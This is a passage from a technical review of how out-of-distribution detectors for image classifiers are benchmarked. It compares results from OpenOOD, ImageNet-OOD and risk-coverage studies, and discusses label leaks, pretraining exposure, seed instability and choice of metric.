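|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, not pretrained | 56.6 | 60.6 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, not pretrained | 59.3 | 66.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 31.0 | 52.6 |

If pretraining helped mainly by making the test classes familiar, it should help more on the overlapping classes (right-hand column). It does for ViT-B, where the miss rate falls by 34 points on the overlapping classes and by 25 on the others. For ConvNeXt-B, it falls by 14 points on the overlapping classes and by 28 on the others. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that overlap makes no substantial difference overall. With only nine classes in one group, the test could easily miss a moderate effect, but it is good evidence that pretraining also helps with classes the classifier has not seen.

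Checking for overlap is harder when the pretraining images come from the web, because they have no fixed list of classes. CLIP's pretraining images probably include many doughnuts and fireworks, but this exposure did not guarantee good results on NINCO. Four vision transformers with CLIP pretraining were at least as accurate on ImageNet as the best ViT-B, but their lowest miss rates on NINCO ranged from 39% to 54%, compared with 27.5% for the ViT-B.

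Whether such exposure is a flaw depends on what the test is used to judge. Pretraining is a real benefit to someone who plans to deploy the model and expects anomalies that are common on the web. But the same test would be poor evidence of how well the model detects anomalies that are new to the world or absent from the web, such as a newly discovered disease or a secret prototype.

### A trained class labelled as unknown

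A mistake in choosing the unknown class can make scores far too low, although exposure usually raises the concern that they are too high. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes such a case, found while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off random parts of a network, records how the output changes, and flags a document if the change is far from the average for in-distribution training documents. With memos as the unknown class, AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance.

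The network had learned memos as one of its classes, and the detector's reference data included them. Memos were therefore ID documents with an OOD label, which corresponds to $p = 1$ in the formula above. Ordinary ID documents with the same label would give an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC for memos was lower because they were closer to the average of the reference data than most ID test documents were.

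Balachandran traced the error to how the split was constructed. The paper that proposed the original method had correctly kept its unknown class out of training. The correction was to remove memos from the training data and retrain the network. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switching off parts of the network | 32.6 | 91.1 |
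| Mahalanobis | 55.5 | 93.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.4 | 92.4 |

The full correction involved training 20 networks on documents, with four different classes left out in turn, and another 15 on newsgroup posts using the same procedure. A quicker check without retraining used advertisements, which the original network had never seen, as the unknown class. This raised AUROC from 32.6% to 93.6%.

Balachandran then developed a test for this kind of leak. It trains a simple classifier on labeled data to separate the supposed anomalies from the ID data. The test reports a leak if this classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 95% while the best ordinary detector stays below 65%. The reasoning is that a class the network has learned should be easy to separate once labels are available, even if a detector whose reference data includes that class scores it as normal.

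In controlled experiments with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. All 52 cases came from four trained networks, so they are not independent. The test was less reliable on the original problem. When applied to the network's own features, as Balachandran recommends, it detected the memo leak in only two of five runs.

Twenty of the clean cases also bear on pretraining, because the network had learned the supposedly unknown class but the detector's reference data left it out. The better of two standard detectors had an AUROC between 81% and 100% in these cases, compared with 25% to 78% when the reference data included the class. A detector could therefore still flag a class that the network had learned. Performance collapsed because the class was included among the examples of normal data.

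Balachandran also applied the test to 24 combinations of networks and standard OOD sets. The test indicated a leak only once, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. That appears to be a false alarm, since CIFAR-10's broad classes are hard to distinguish from CIFAR-100's finer ones. Using a separate dataset for the anomalies keeps them out of the detector's reference data, so leaks into that data are mainly a risk when researchers split one dataset into known and unknown classes. The networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet, and the test was not designed to detect exposure to anomalies during pretraining.

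## Controlled comparisons of many detectors

Papers that propose a new detector usually include a table in which it beats older ones. Zhang and colleagues looked at the tests in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets, so results from different papers are hard to combine. A controlled comparison runs all the detectors again and keeps four things the same:

- the classifier's weights;
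- the ID and OOD test images, including how they are cropped and resized;
- the data available for tuning;
- the metric, including which class is positive.

How the classifier is trained matters as much as the choice of detector. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier, MSP has a near-OOD AUROC of 76.0%. ASH, a detector that deletes most of the activations in a late layer before computing a score, reaches 78.2%, which is 2.2 points higher. ASH gains another 4.0 points, reaching 82.2%, when the classifier is trained with AugMix, which randomly alters the training images.

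Some detectors require their own training, so they cannot share weights with the rest. For these, researchers can only keep the architecture, training data and number of training runs the same.

### What OpenOOD v1.5 corrected

The first large shared benchmark was Yang, Wang and colleagues' *OpenOOD* (2022), which put 35 methods and nine benchmarks into one codebase. Zhang and colleagues revised it as version 1.5 and corrected several flaws:

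- In version 1, the extra images for training with outliers included classes that also appeared in the OOD test sets. Detectors could learn those classes from examples, which made the task ordinary classification. In version 1.5, the anomalies for training, validation and testing have no classes in common.
- Version 1 reported a single training run. Version 1.5 averages three, except on ImageNet-1K, where it mostly uses existing weights.
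- Version 1 included ImageNet-O, which Zhang and colleagues consider biased. Version 1.5 leaves it out.

The positive class also changed from ID to OOD, so AUPR and FPR95 are not comparable between the versions.

The new test sets seem to have changed the ranking on ImageNet. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) report in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* that the nearest-neighbour detector came first on near-OOD images in version 1, with an AUROC of 80.8%, and ViM came second. In version 1.5, with the same kind of classifier, the nearest-neighbour detector is 15th of 19 and ViM is 14th, both below MSP. Version 1.5 replaced the near-OOD sets Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O with SSB-hard and NINCO, and moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group.

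### The four benchmarks

| Known classes | Classifier | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Source of validation anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O |
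| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 and two transformers | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 uses 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and needs less computing power. Both ImageNet benchmarks sort their OOD sets into two groups based on how well existing detectors do on each set.

The validation anomalies come from the same collection as one of the test sets. On ImageNet, they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set, so tuning probably favours settings that suit far-OOD images. Few users facing rare anomalies would have that many examples to tune on.

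### Results on ImageNet-1K

The table gives AUROC in percent for ten of the detectors that work on an already trained classifier. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 | 75.3 | 78.5 |
| ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 | 86.4 | 89.8 | 92.2 |
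| MaxLogit | 76.5 | 89.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 |
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| ODIN | 74.8 | 89.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 92.7 | 88.7 | 93.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 93.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 89.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every setting. ASH ranks first of 19 detectors on both groups of OOD images for ImageNet-1K, but only 16th of 20 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, where the nearest-neighbour detector ranks first.

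Detectors' near-OOD rankings on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to their rankings on ImageNet-1K. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published results, is only 0.28, compared with 0.83 between ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, which share their OOD sets. A researcher who cannot run the full ImageNet benchmark would learn much more from the 200-class version than from CIFAR-10.

Even on ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD and far-OOD rankings correlate at only 0.42. Fourteen of the other 18 detectors beat MSP on far-OOD images, but only six do on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because researchers mainly used far-OOD sets to design and test their methods.

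The ranking also depends on the classifier. ASH and ReAct do much worse on the two transformers than on ResNet-50, while relative Mahalanobis does better. The transformers are about five points more accurate on ImageNet but show no clear advantage in detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most detectors were designed for convolutional networks.

Methods that change how the network is trained do best on small datasets. RotPred, which also trains the network to predict how an image has been rotated, reaches 92.7% on near-OOD and 96.6% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-1K it reaches 76.5% and 90.0%, and falls well behind ASH on far-OOD images.

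None of these scores reflect computing time. MSP, MaxLogit and ReAct add little time to running the classifier, but ASH and the nearest-neighbour detector can be orders of magnitude slower.

### How averaging shapes the ranking

Zhang and colleagues average AUROC over the datasets in each group, so SSB-hard counts as much as the much smaller NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in SSB-hard, so a perfect detector would score only about 79% on it. The same detector would score 100% on NINCO, for an average of 90%. Pooling the images would lower its overall score to about 81%, because SSB-hard would make up 89% of the anomalies.

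One reason to keep SSB-hard is that its images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet-1K, so detectors can't rely much on differences in source. Another is that it covers 980 classes, compared with 64 in NINCO. But Zhang and colleagues cite the audit without correcting for the contamination. A cleaned version would be better than keeping the set as it is or dropping it. Until one is in general use, a lead of a point or two in the near-OOD average is weak evidence unless it also appears on NINCO alone.

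The order of two detectors can depend on how their near-OOD and far-OOD results are averaged. On ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit leads ViM on near-OOD images and trails it on far-OOD ones. MaxLogit is ahead overall, 83.0% to 82.4%, if the two groups count equally. If the five datasets count equally, ViM leads by 84.4% to 84.3%, because three of the five are far-OOD.

Differences between detectors also tend to be larger on the easier sets. ASH leads MSP by 10.5 points on far-OOD images and by 2.2 on near-OOD ones, so an overall average would mostly reflect performance on far-OOD images. The near-OOD column is a better guide than such an average for someone who expects anomalies that resemble the known classes.

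### Altered images of known classes

In ordinary use, ID images also vary. Full-spectrum detection tests this by adding altered images of known classes to the ID side and leaving the OOD sets unchanged. Zhang and colleagues use three sources:

- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions (a sample of 10,000 images);
- ImageNet-R, which has drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions;
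- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

A detector should accept all of these and still flag the anomalies. Near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K falls by more than 10 points for most detectors. MSP drops from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which groups the known classes into broader categories during training, drops the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

These figures understate the problem, because almost half of the ID images are unaltered (45,000, against about 50,000 altered ones). The overall AUROC is a weighted average over the two groups, so MSP's AUROC on the altered images alone must be about 47%. This means that MSP gives an altered image of a known class a higher anomaly score than a near-OOD image slightly more than half the time.

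Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure. However, the classifier's accuracy also falls, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so the classifier also misclassifies many of the images that a detector wrongly flags. A user who wants warnings about unreliable answers might welcome these flags. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), which tested 20 detectors on classifiers trained with partly incorrect labels, likewise found that detectors are poor at separating misclassified in-distribution images from anomalies.

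*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) proposes a metric for this situation called outlier-aware accuracy. At each threshold, it counts the accepted images that the classifier labels correctly and the flagged OOD images that it would have mislabelled, then divides by the total number of images. The OOD images include altered images of known classes. Averaged over all thresholds, the metric is 0.661 for MSP, 0.658 for MaxLogit and 0.655 for energy. This reverses their order by overall AUROC in the same study, although the differences are tiny.

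### Retraining the same classifier

Szyc and colleagues tested whether detector rankings stay the same after small changes that hardly affect a classifier's accuracy. They compared seven detectors, using equal numbers of ID images and anomalies. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. Accuracy averaged 92.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The table gives the mean AUROC for five of the detectors and the gap between each detector's best and worst runs. The local outlier factor compares the density of training images around a new image with the density around its neighbours.

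| Detector | SVHN, mean | SVHN, gap | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8% | 3.3 | 85.9% | 1.3 |
| MaxLogit | 84.4% | 4.8 | 87.7% | 1.3 |
| Local outlier factor | 83.0% | 27.8 | 60.2% | 13.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3% | 23.0 | 63.9% | 21.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.8% | 50.0 | 64.3% | 24.1 |

The nearest-neighbour detector ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the seed, when SVHN's house numbers were the anomalies. But with CIFAR-100 as anomalies, energy came first, MaxLogit second and MSP third in all ten runs.

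Other changes had similar effects:

- Three public versions of ResNet, all between 92.9% and 94.5% accurate, gave MaxLogit an AUROC of 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1% on SVHN.
- Ten different divisions of CIFAR-100 into training and test images changed MaxLogit's AUROC on SVHN by up to 22.7 points.
- Stopping the training a few epochs earlier or later could change the order of the detectors on SVHN.
- Changes in data augmentation had very large effects but also changed the accuracy. Energy had an AUROC of 93.5% on SVHN after training with cropped and padded images and 29.1% after training with MixUp, which blends pairs of images.

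By contrast, drawing a different 10,000 anomalies from the same dataset changed AUROC by only about one point and hardly affected the ranking. Error margins that account only for the choice of test images can therefore leave out most of the uncertainty.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors are unstable because they have to model each class from 5,000 training images in a space of about 2,000 dimensions. Detectors that use the classifier's outputs depend on its decision boundaries, which change less. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when they trained a language model on news articles with eight different seeds, the AUROC of MSP, which uses the outputs, varied by 35.7 points, while that of the feature-based nearest-neighbour detector varied by only 14.8.

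The instability also seems unusually large in the networks that Szyc and colleagues trained. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average AUROC of 90.6% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three runs. Novello and colleagues report almost the same figure, 90.7%, on that benchmark. Szyc and colleagues used a much deeper ResNet, and their average of 64.3% on CIFAR-100 suggests that something in the network or the implementation was a poor fit for the method. Their results are good evidence that results from one training run can be misleading, but not that all detector rankings are arbitrary.

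They recommend training several times and reporting confidence intervals, which takes a lot of compute for large classifiers. The ImageNet-1K results of Zhang and colleagues mostly come from one set of weights per architecture, so they do not show how much the ranking would change after retraining.

### Whether the metrics agree

Szyc and colleagues repeat the comparisons with other metrics in the supplement to their paper. For three versions of ResNet and two kinds of anomaly, the same detector scores best on both AUROC and AUPR in all six cases. That detector also has the best true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95%, which is 100% minus FPR95, in only three of the six.

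In the experiment with ten seeds, MSP had the best average AUROC on SVHN, but its average FPR95 was 74.5%. The local outlier factor had a lower average AUROC and an FPR95 of 62.3%, so it was the better choice on average for a user who needed a true positive rate of 95%.

Half of the images in these tests were anomalies, so the agreement between AUROC and AUPR is weak evidence about how detectors perform when anomalies are rare. Different detectors might score best at a realistic base rate.

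Wang and colleagues use AUROC for their main results because they found that other metrics correlated strongly with it. Even with a strong correlation, the best detectors can rank differently under another metric. The overall AUROC of their detectors ranges from 61% to 93% with ordinary training, and almost any sensible metric would separate the two ends of that range. Zhang and colleagues publish AUPR and FPR95 in an online table but use AUROC in the paper. They also choose each detector's settings by AUROC, which could put some detectors at a disadvantage on the other two metrics.

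### Open-set recognition and larger datasets

Open-set recognition has nearly the same aim as OOD detection, but its researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes. Wang and colleagues tested methods from both fields on six OOD sets and four open-set tasks, and averaged the results over five runs.

Methods that did well in one field usually did well in the other. With ordinary training, energy averaged 94.5% on the OOD sets and 90.3% on the open-set tasks, compared with 93.4% and 88.9% for MSP. One exception was GODIN, a variant of ODIN, which had the best average on the OOD sets (97.2%) but did worse than MSP on the open-set tasks (86.2%). Results on separate datasets are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to how well a detector recognises new classes from the same source.

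Outlier Exposure, which trains on unrelated images, was the best training method on the small datasets, averaging 98.6% on the OOD sets with MSP as the score. Wang and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, each with an easy and a hard set of unknown classes. The table gives AUROC with MaxLogit, and its last column averages all eight tests.

| Training | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | Average of eight |
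|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% | 75.1% | 84.1% |
| Outlier Exposure with scenes (Places) | 82.4% | 75.6% | 81.0% |
| Outlier Exposure with web photographs (YFCC15M) | 79.4% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

(The paper gives lower averages for the last two rows, 80.8% and 71.1%, which do not match its individual results.)

The choice of training outliers seems to matter more than scale for Outlier Exposure, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the method performs poorly at scale. The scene images helped slightly on ImageNet, and the lower average comes from the birds, cars and aircraft. Wang and colleagues also found that detection was better when the training outliers were closer to the test anomalies in the network's feature space. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. Outlier Exposure had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, 88.3%, with training outliers that resembled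 Tiny ImageNet, one of the two test sets. On far-OOD images it reached only 81.4%, lower than several methods that used no outliers. Outlier Exposure is therefore risky when nobody knows what the anomalies will look like.

Wang and colleagues recommend MaxLogit and energy as the scores that hold up best at scale. Both respond to the size of the network's feature vector, which tends to be smaller for unfamiliar images. But in their large tests with ordinary training, the advantage comes entirely from altered images of known classes:

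| Score | New classes | Altered images of known classes |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.7% | 75.5% |
| MaxLogit | 80.7% | 77.9% |
| Energy | 80.7% | 78.1% |

Wang and colleagues count altered images as anomalies, so for them a high value in the last column is good. Zhang and colleagues count altered images as ID images that a detector should accept, so the same result would count against MaxLogit and energy. On new classes, the three scores are nearly equal.

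### Tuning without the test anomalies

Tuning on the test anomalies inflates a result in two ways. The first is chance. Suppose a detector has 20 equally good settings, and each setting's AUROC has a standard error of 2.9 points, as in a test with 50 anomalies and a true AUROC of 90%. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would look 5.4 points better than it is, on average. In practice the errors are correlated because all the settings are tested on the same images. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain would be 1.7 points, which is still more than the improvement reported for many new methods. The inflation from chance shrinks as the number of anomalies grows.

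A larger test set does not remove the second source of inflation, because the best setting for house numbers may really differ from the best one for textures. A researcher who tunes on each test set separately uses information that a user would not have.

Zhang and colleagues criticise ODIN, among other methods, for being tuned on test data. When tuned on their separate validation anomalies, ODIN does worse than MSP on both CIFAR-10 groups, although it beat MSP by a wide margin in the original ODIN paper. The two papers used different networks and anomalies, so tuning may explain only part of the change. Wang and colleagues averaged the results of ODIN and ReAct over five settings each. They found that both methods were unstable and that ReAct's best setting differed between datasets. The average is a reasonable estimate of performance for someone with no basis for choosing a setting, but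 it is too pessimistic for someone with useful validation data.

When no anomalies are available, the safest choice is a detector with nothing to tune, such as MSP or MaxLogit. On ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit is only 1.7 points behind ASH on near-OOD images, but 6.2 points behind on far-OOD ones. Researchers can also leave some known classes out of training, tune the detector on those, and then retrain the classifier on all classes with the same settings. The left-out classes are realistic stand-ins for near-OOD images but may be poor ones for images from a broken camera or of an entirely different kind of scene. Using several kinds of stand-in and choosing a setting that works acceptably on all of them would reduce this risk. Researchers can also report results across the whole range of plausible settings to show how much the results depend on the choice.

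### The leaderboard and vision-language models

The project also has a public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), with separate rankings for the four standard benchmarks and the two full-spectrum ones. In January 2026, the latest announcement on the page was its June 2023 launch. The leaderboard includes combinations of training methods and detectors, so a high rank may be due to the classifier. For example, the highest near-OOD result on ImageNet-1K in the accompanying paper is 82.2%, from ASH with AugMix training.

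Newer comparisons show that detector rankings can quickly become outdated when classifiers change. Plain Mahalanobis ranked 17th of 19 on near-OOD images in Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 results, but a modified version did best on ImageNet-O with the strongest classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two models with large-scale pretraining, using MSP and MaxLogit. CLIP, without training on ImageNet, was much better at detecting far-OOD images than an ImageNet classifier with a vision transformer of the same size, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2, with a final layer trained on ImageNet, was better than the ImageNet classifier in every comparison. Pretraining may have exposed both models to some of the test objects.

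Wang and colleagues found that CLIP does not follow the usual relationship between accuracy and detection unless the researcher trains a final layer on top of it. Results for ordinary classifiers may therefore be a poor guide to vision-language models.

A fair comparison of vision-language models must also keep the text fixed. These models recognise classes by their names, so the wording of the prompts can affect every score. Some detectors also use a list of possible unknown objects. Using such a list lowered the average miss rate on ImageNet-O in tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues. If the list contains the names of the test anomalies, the researcher has in effect tuned the detector on the test set, even without using any of its images.

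## Whether benchmark scores predict usefulness in an application

Most benchmarks score a detector on how well it flags images of new classes. Someone running a classifier in a hospital or a nature reserve may care more about whether the classifier's predictions are correct. Researchers disagree about which images a detector should reject, and that choice affects how detectors rank.

### Three definitions of what to reject

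Suppose a classifier for wildlife cameras has only two classes, fox and badger. The table shows what a detector should do with four photographs under each definition.

| Photograph | Reject new classes | Reject anything that looks different | Reject the classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deer | reject | reject | reject |
| A fox in fog, labelled "fox" | accept | reject | accept |
| A fox in fog, labelled "badger" | accept | reject | reject |
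| An ordinary fox, labelled "badger" | accept | accept | reject |

Ahmed and Courville wanted detectors to reject only new classes, as full-spectrum detection also requires. That aim suits someone looking for unknown species. Rejecting anything that looks different makes sense when nobody has checked how the classifier performs under a change such as a new scanner. Rejecting the classifier's errors suits a user who only wants reliable labels, but whether a photograph should be rejected can then depend on the classifier.

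### Judging each image by the classifier's answer

In *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao argue that a detector should reject every input the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason. It should always reject images of new classes, because every label the classifier could give them is wrong.

Their first experiment shows the problem with rejecting all altered images. They applied MSP, with a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, to the drawings and other artistic images in ImageNet-R.

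| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | Share of ImageNet-R accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 87.7% | 96.1% |

A benchmark that counted every accepted drawing as a mistake would rank the most accurate classifier last. Accepting every drawing would also be wrong, because even that classifier mislabels 12% of drawings.

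Averly and Chao therefore set the threshold to accept 95% of the ID images that the classifier labels correctly. At that threshold, they measure:

- the share of new-class images that the detector accepts;
- the share of mislabelled ID images that it accepts;
- the F1 score on altered images of known classes, with correctly labelled images as the positive class.

The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of all ID images, forces a detector to accept some that the classifier mislabelled. If a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 ID images correctly, a detector that accepts 950 must include at least 190 of the 240 mislabelled ones, or 79%, even if it can detect every error. The new threshold requires it to accept only 722 images, all of which could be correctly labelled. In the experiments, all five detectors also accepted a smaller share of new-class images under the new threshold, and MSP improved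 most.

MSP was the best of the five detectors at rejecting mislabelled ID images with every classifier, and generally the best on altered images. No detector was clearly best on new classes.

Averly and Chao also found higher F1 scores for classifiers that were more accurate on altered images, and concluded that a more robust classifier makes errors easier to separate from correct answers. Much of this relationship is arithmetic. If the classifier's accuracy is $a$, a detector that accepts everything has a precision of $a$ and a recall of 100%, so

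$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

On ImageNet-R, this gives 53% for ResNet-50 and 93% for the large CLIP model without any detection at all.

### ImageNet-OOD

A detector that scores well on new classes may really be responding to a change of style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set to separate the two. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, so its images look much like the known ones. They removed several kinds of class from the candidates:

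- the 1,000 known classes, and every class above or below one of them in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream;
- all living things, because WordNet places them inconsistently (it does not list cattle under "herbivore");
- classes close enough to known ones to count as a variation on them, as a cat might for a classifier that has learned to tell dogs from vehicles;
- classes that people confuse by eye, such as violas and violins.

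The last step took 20 hours of manual selection, and checking individual images took another six. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O comes from another source. The third results column uses ImageNet-R as the in-distribution (ID) images. In the last column, the detector has to reject both new classes and mislabelled ID images.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R | All classifier errors |
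|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| MaxLogit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 |

ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but loses to it on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight newer detectors beats MSP by even one point. When ImageNet-R is the in-distribution data, every detector is below 50%, so each usually scores a drawing of a known object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unknown one.

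In the last two columns that include MaxLogit's scores on ordinary ID images, MaxLogit beats MSP at detecting new classes but loses at detecting errors. Yang and colleagues explain that the two detectors rank new-class images almost identically, but MaxLogit gives lower anomaly scores to ID images that the classifier mislabels. This helps when the aim is to accept all ID images but hurts when the aim is to catch errors.

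Detectors have also been tested on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so AUROC should be about 50% on any test set. AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred photographs as anomalous and accepted noisy ones as normal. The scores evidently respond to simple image properties even when the network is untrained.

The drop from OpenImage-O to ImageNet-OOD is weaker evidence about style because the two sets also contain different objects. ImageNet-OOD contains no living things, so it cannot be used to test how well a detector separates an unfamiliar animal from the many animals in ImageNet-1K, which is the problem a wildlife researcher would have.

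### Risk and coverage

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) note in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most papers justify OOD detection as a way to stop a classifier from failing unnoticed. They object that researchers then test whether detectors recognise outliers but never check whether they catch the classifier's failures.

Their preferred metric is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of images the detector accepts, and risk is the share of accepted images that the classifier gets wrong. For $n$ images in order of confidence, AURC is the average risk as the detector accepts one image, then two, and so on:

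$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident images}}{k}$$

The metric combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its confidence ranking, and lower values are better. For example, on five images, classifier A makes one error, which has the fourth-highest confidence, while classifier B makes two errors, which have the lowest confidence.

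| | Accuracy | AUROC for detecting errors | Risk at each coverage | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 0, 0, 0, 25%, 20% | 9% |
| B | 60% | 100% | 0, 0, 0, 25%, 40% | 13% |

AUROC favours B, although B makes more errors and its risk is at least as high at every coverage. Something similar happened with ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to predict whether the classifier is right. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC for detecting errors than MSP averaged over 50 random variations of the network. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged MSP had the better AURC.

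The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) depends on how common errors are. With random confidence scores, the expected risk is the same at every coverage, so the expected AURC equals the overall error rate. A test set with thousands of new-class images therefore gives a much higher AURC than images from a wildlife camera that rarely photographs a new species.

Jaeger and colleagues compared detectors on several datasets, including wildlife camera photographs (iWildCam) and microscope images of tissue (CAMELYON). Some results with a vision transformer are below, as AURC in percent. The new-class tests leave out ID images that the classifier mislabels.

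| Test | MSP | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, ordinary test images | 8.6 | 11.1 | 18.8 |
| Wildlife, shifted images of known classes | 7.1 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| Wildlife, new classes | 26.7 | 27.1 | 36.0 |
| Tissue, shifted images of known classes | 6.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |

The Mahalanobis method performs best only in the last row, which is a standard OOD benchmark. In the study as a whole, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures.

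The study also found that rounding puts MSP at a disadvantage. With 32-bit numbers, the softmax rounds many high confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%. That gain is larger than most new detectors offer, and it suggests that some published comparisons that use transformers underrate MSP.

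### Whether a classifier can recognise new classes at all

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that neither logits nor feature distances measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. Logits measure uncertainty about which known label is right, and feature distances measure how unusual the image's features are. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes and isn't trained to learn others. A network that tells cats from dogs may therefore confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

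In one experiment, a network learned to classify three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) with 95% accuracy. When dogs were the anomalies, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%.

A classifier can also be uncertain about known objects and confident about unfamiliar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several known objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose. Logit-based detectors separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Detectors performed at chance on the "striped" images from the Describable Textures Dataset, which the classifier labels confidently. This example is less convincing because Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects, such as a zebra, among the texture images.

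To estimate how much error no detector could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID images and anomalies. They call the gap between its AUROC and 100% irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, the gap was more than 5 points even for a very large DINOv2 network. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features, and so might a detector that reads earlier layers of the network.

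Their evidence on choosing features is stronger. They used the anomalies to find the directions in feature space that best separated anomalies from ID images, and using these directions raised Mahalanobis's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist plants, so a user who doesn't know what the anomalies will look like can't know which features to use.

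The same difficulty affects methods that model the ID data directly, as a one-dimensional example from the paper shows. ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data treats values far from 0 in either direction as anomalous, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Treating higher values as more anomalous gives 92.1%, because most anomalies are above 0. The best detector therefore depends on the anomalies as well as on the ID data.

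Li and colleagues also reject the usual remedies. More training data reduces uncertainty about a model's parameters, so methods that rely on this uncertainty become less effective. Training on outliers helped with most kinds of new class, but it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%.

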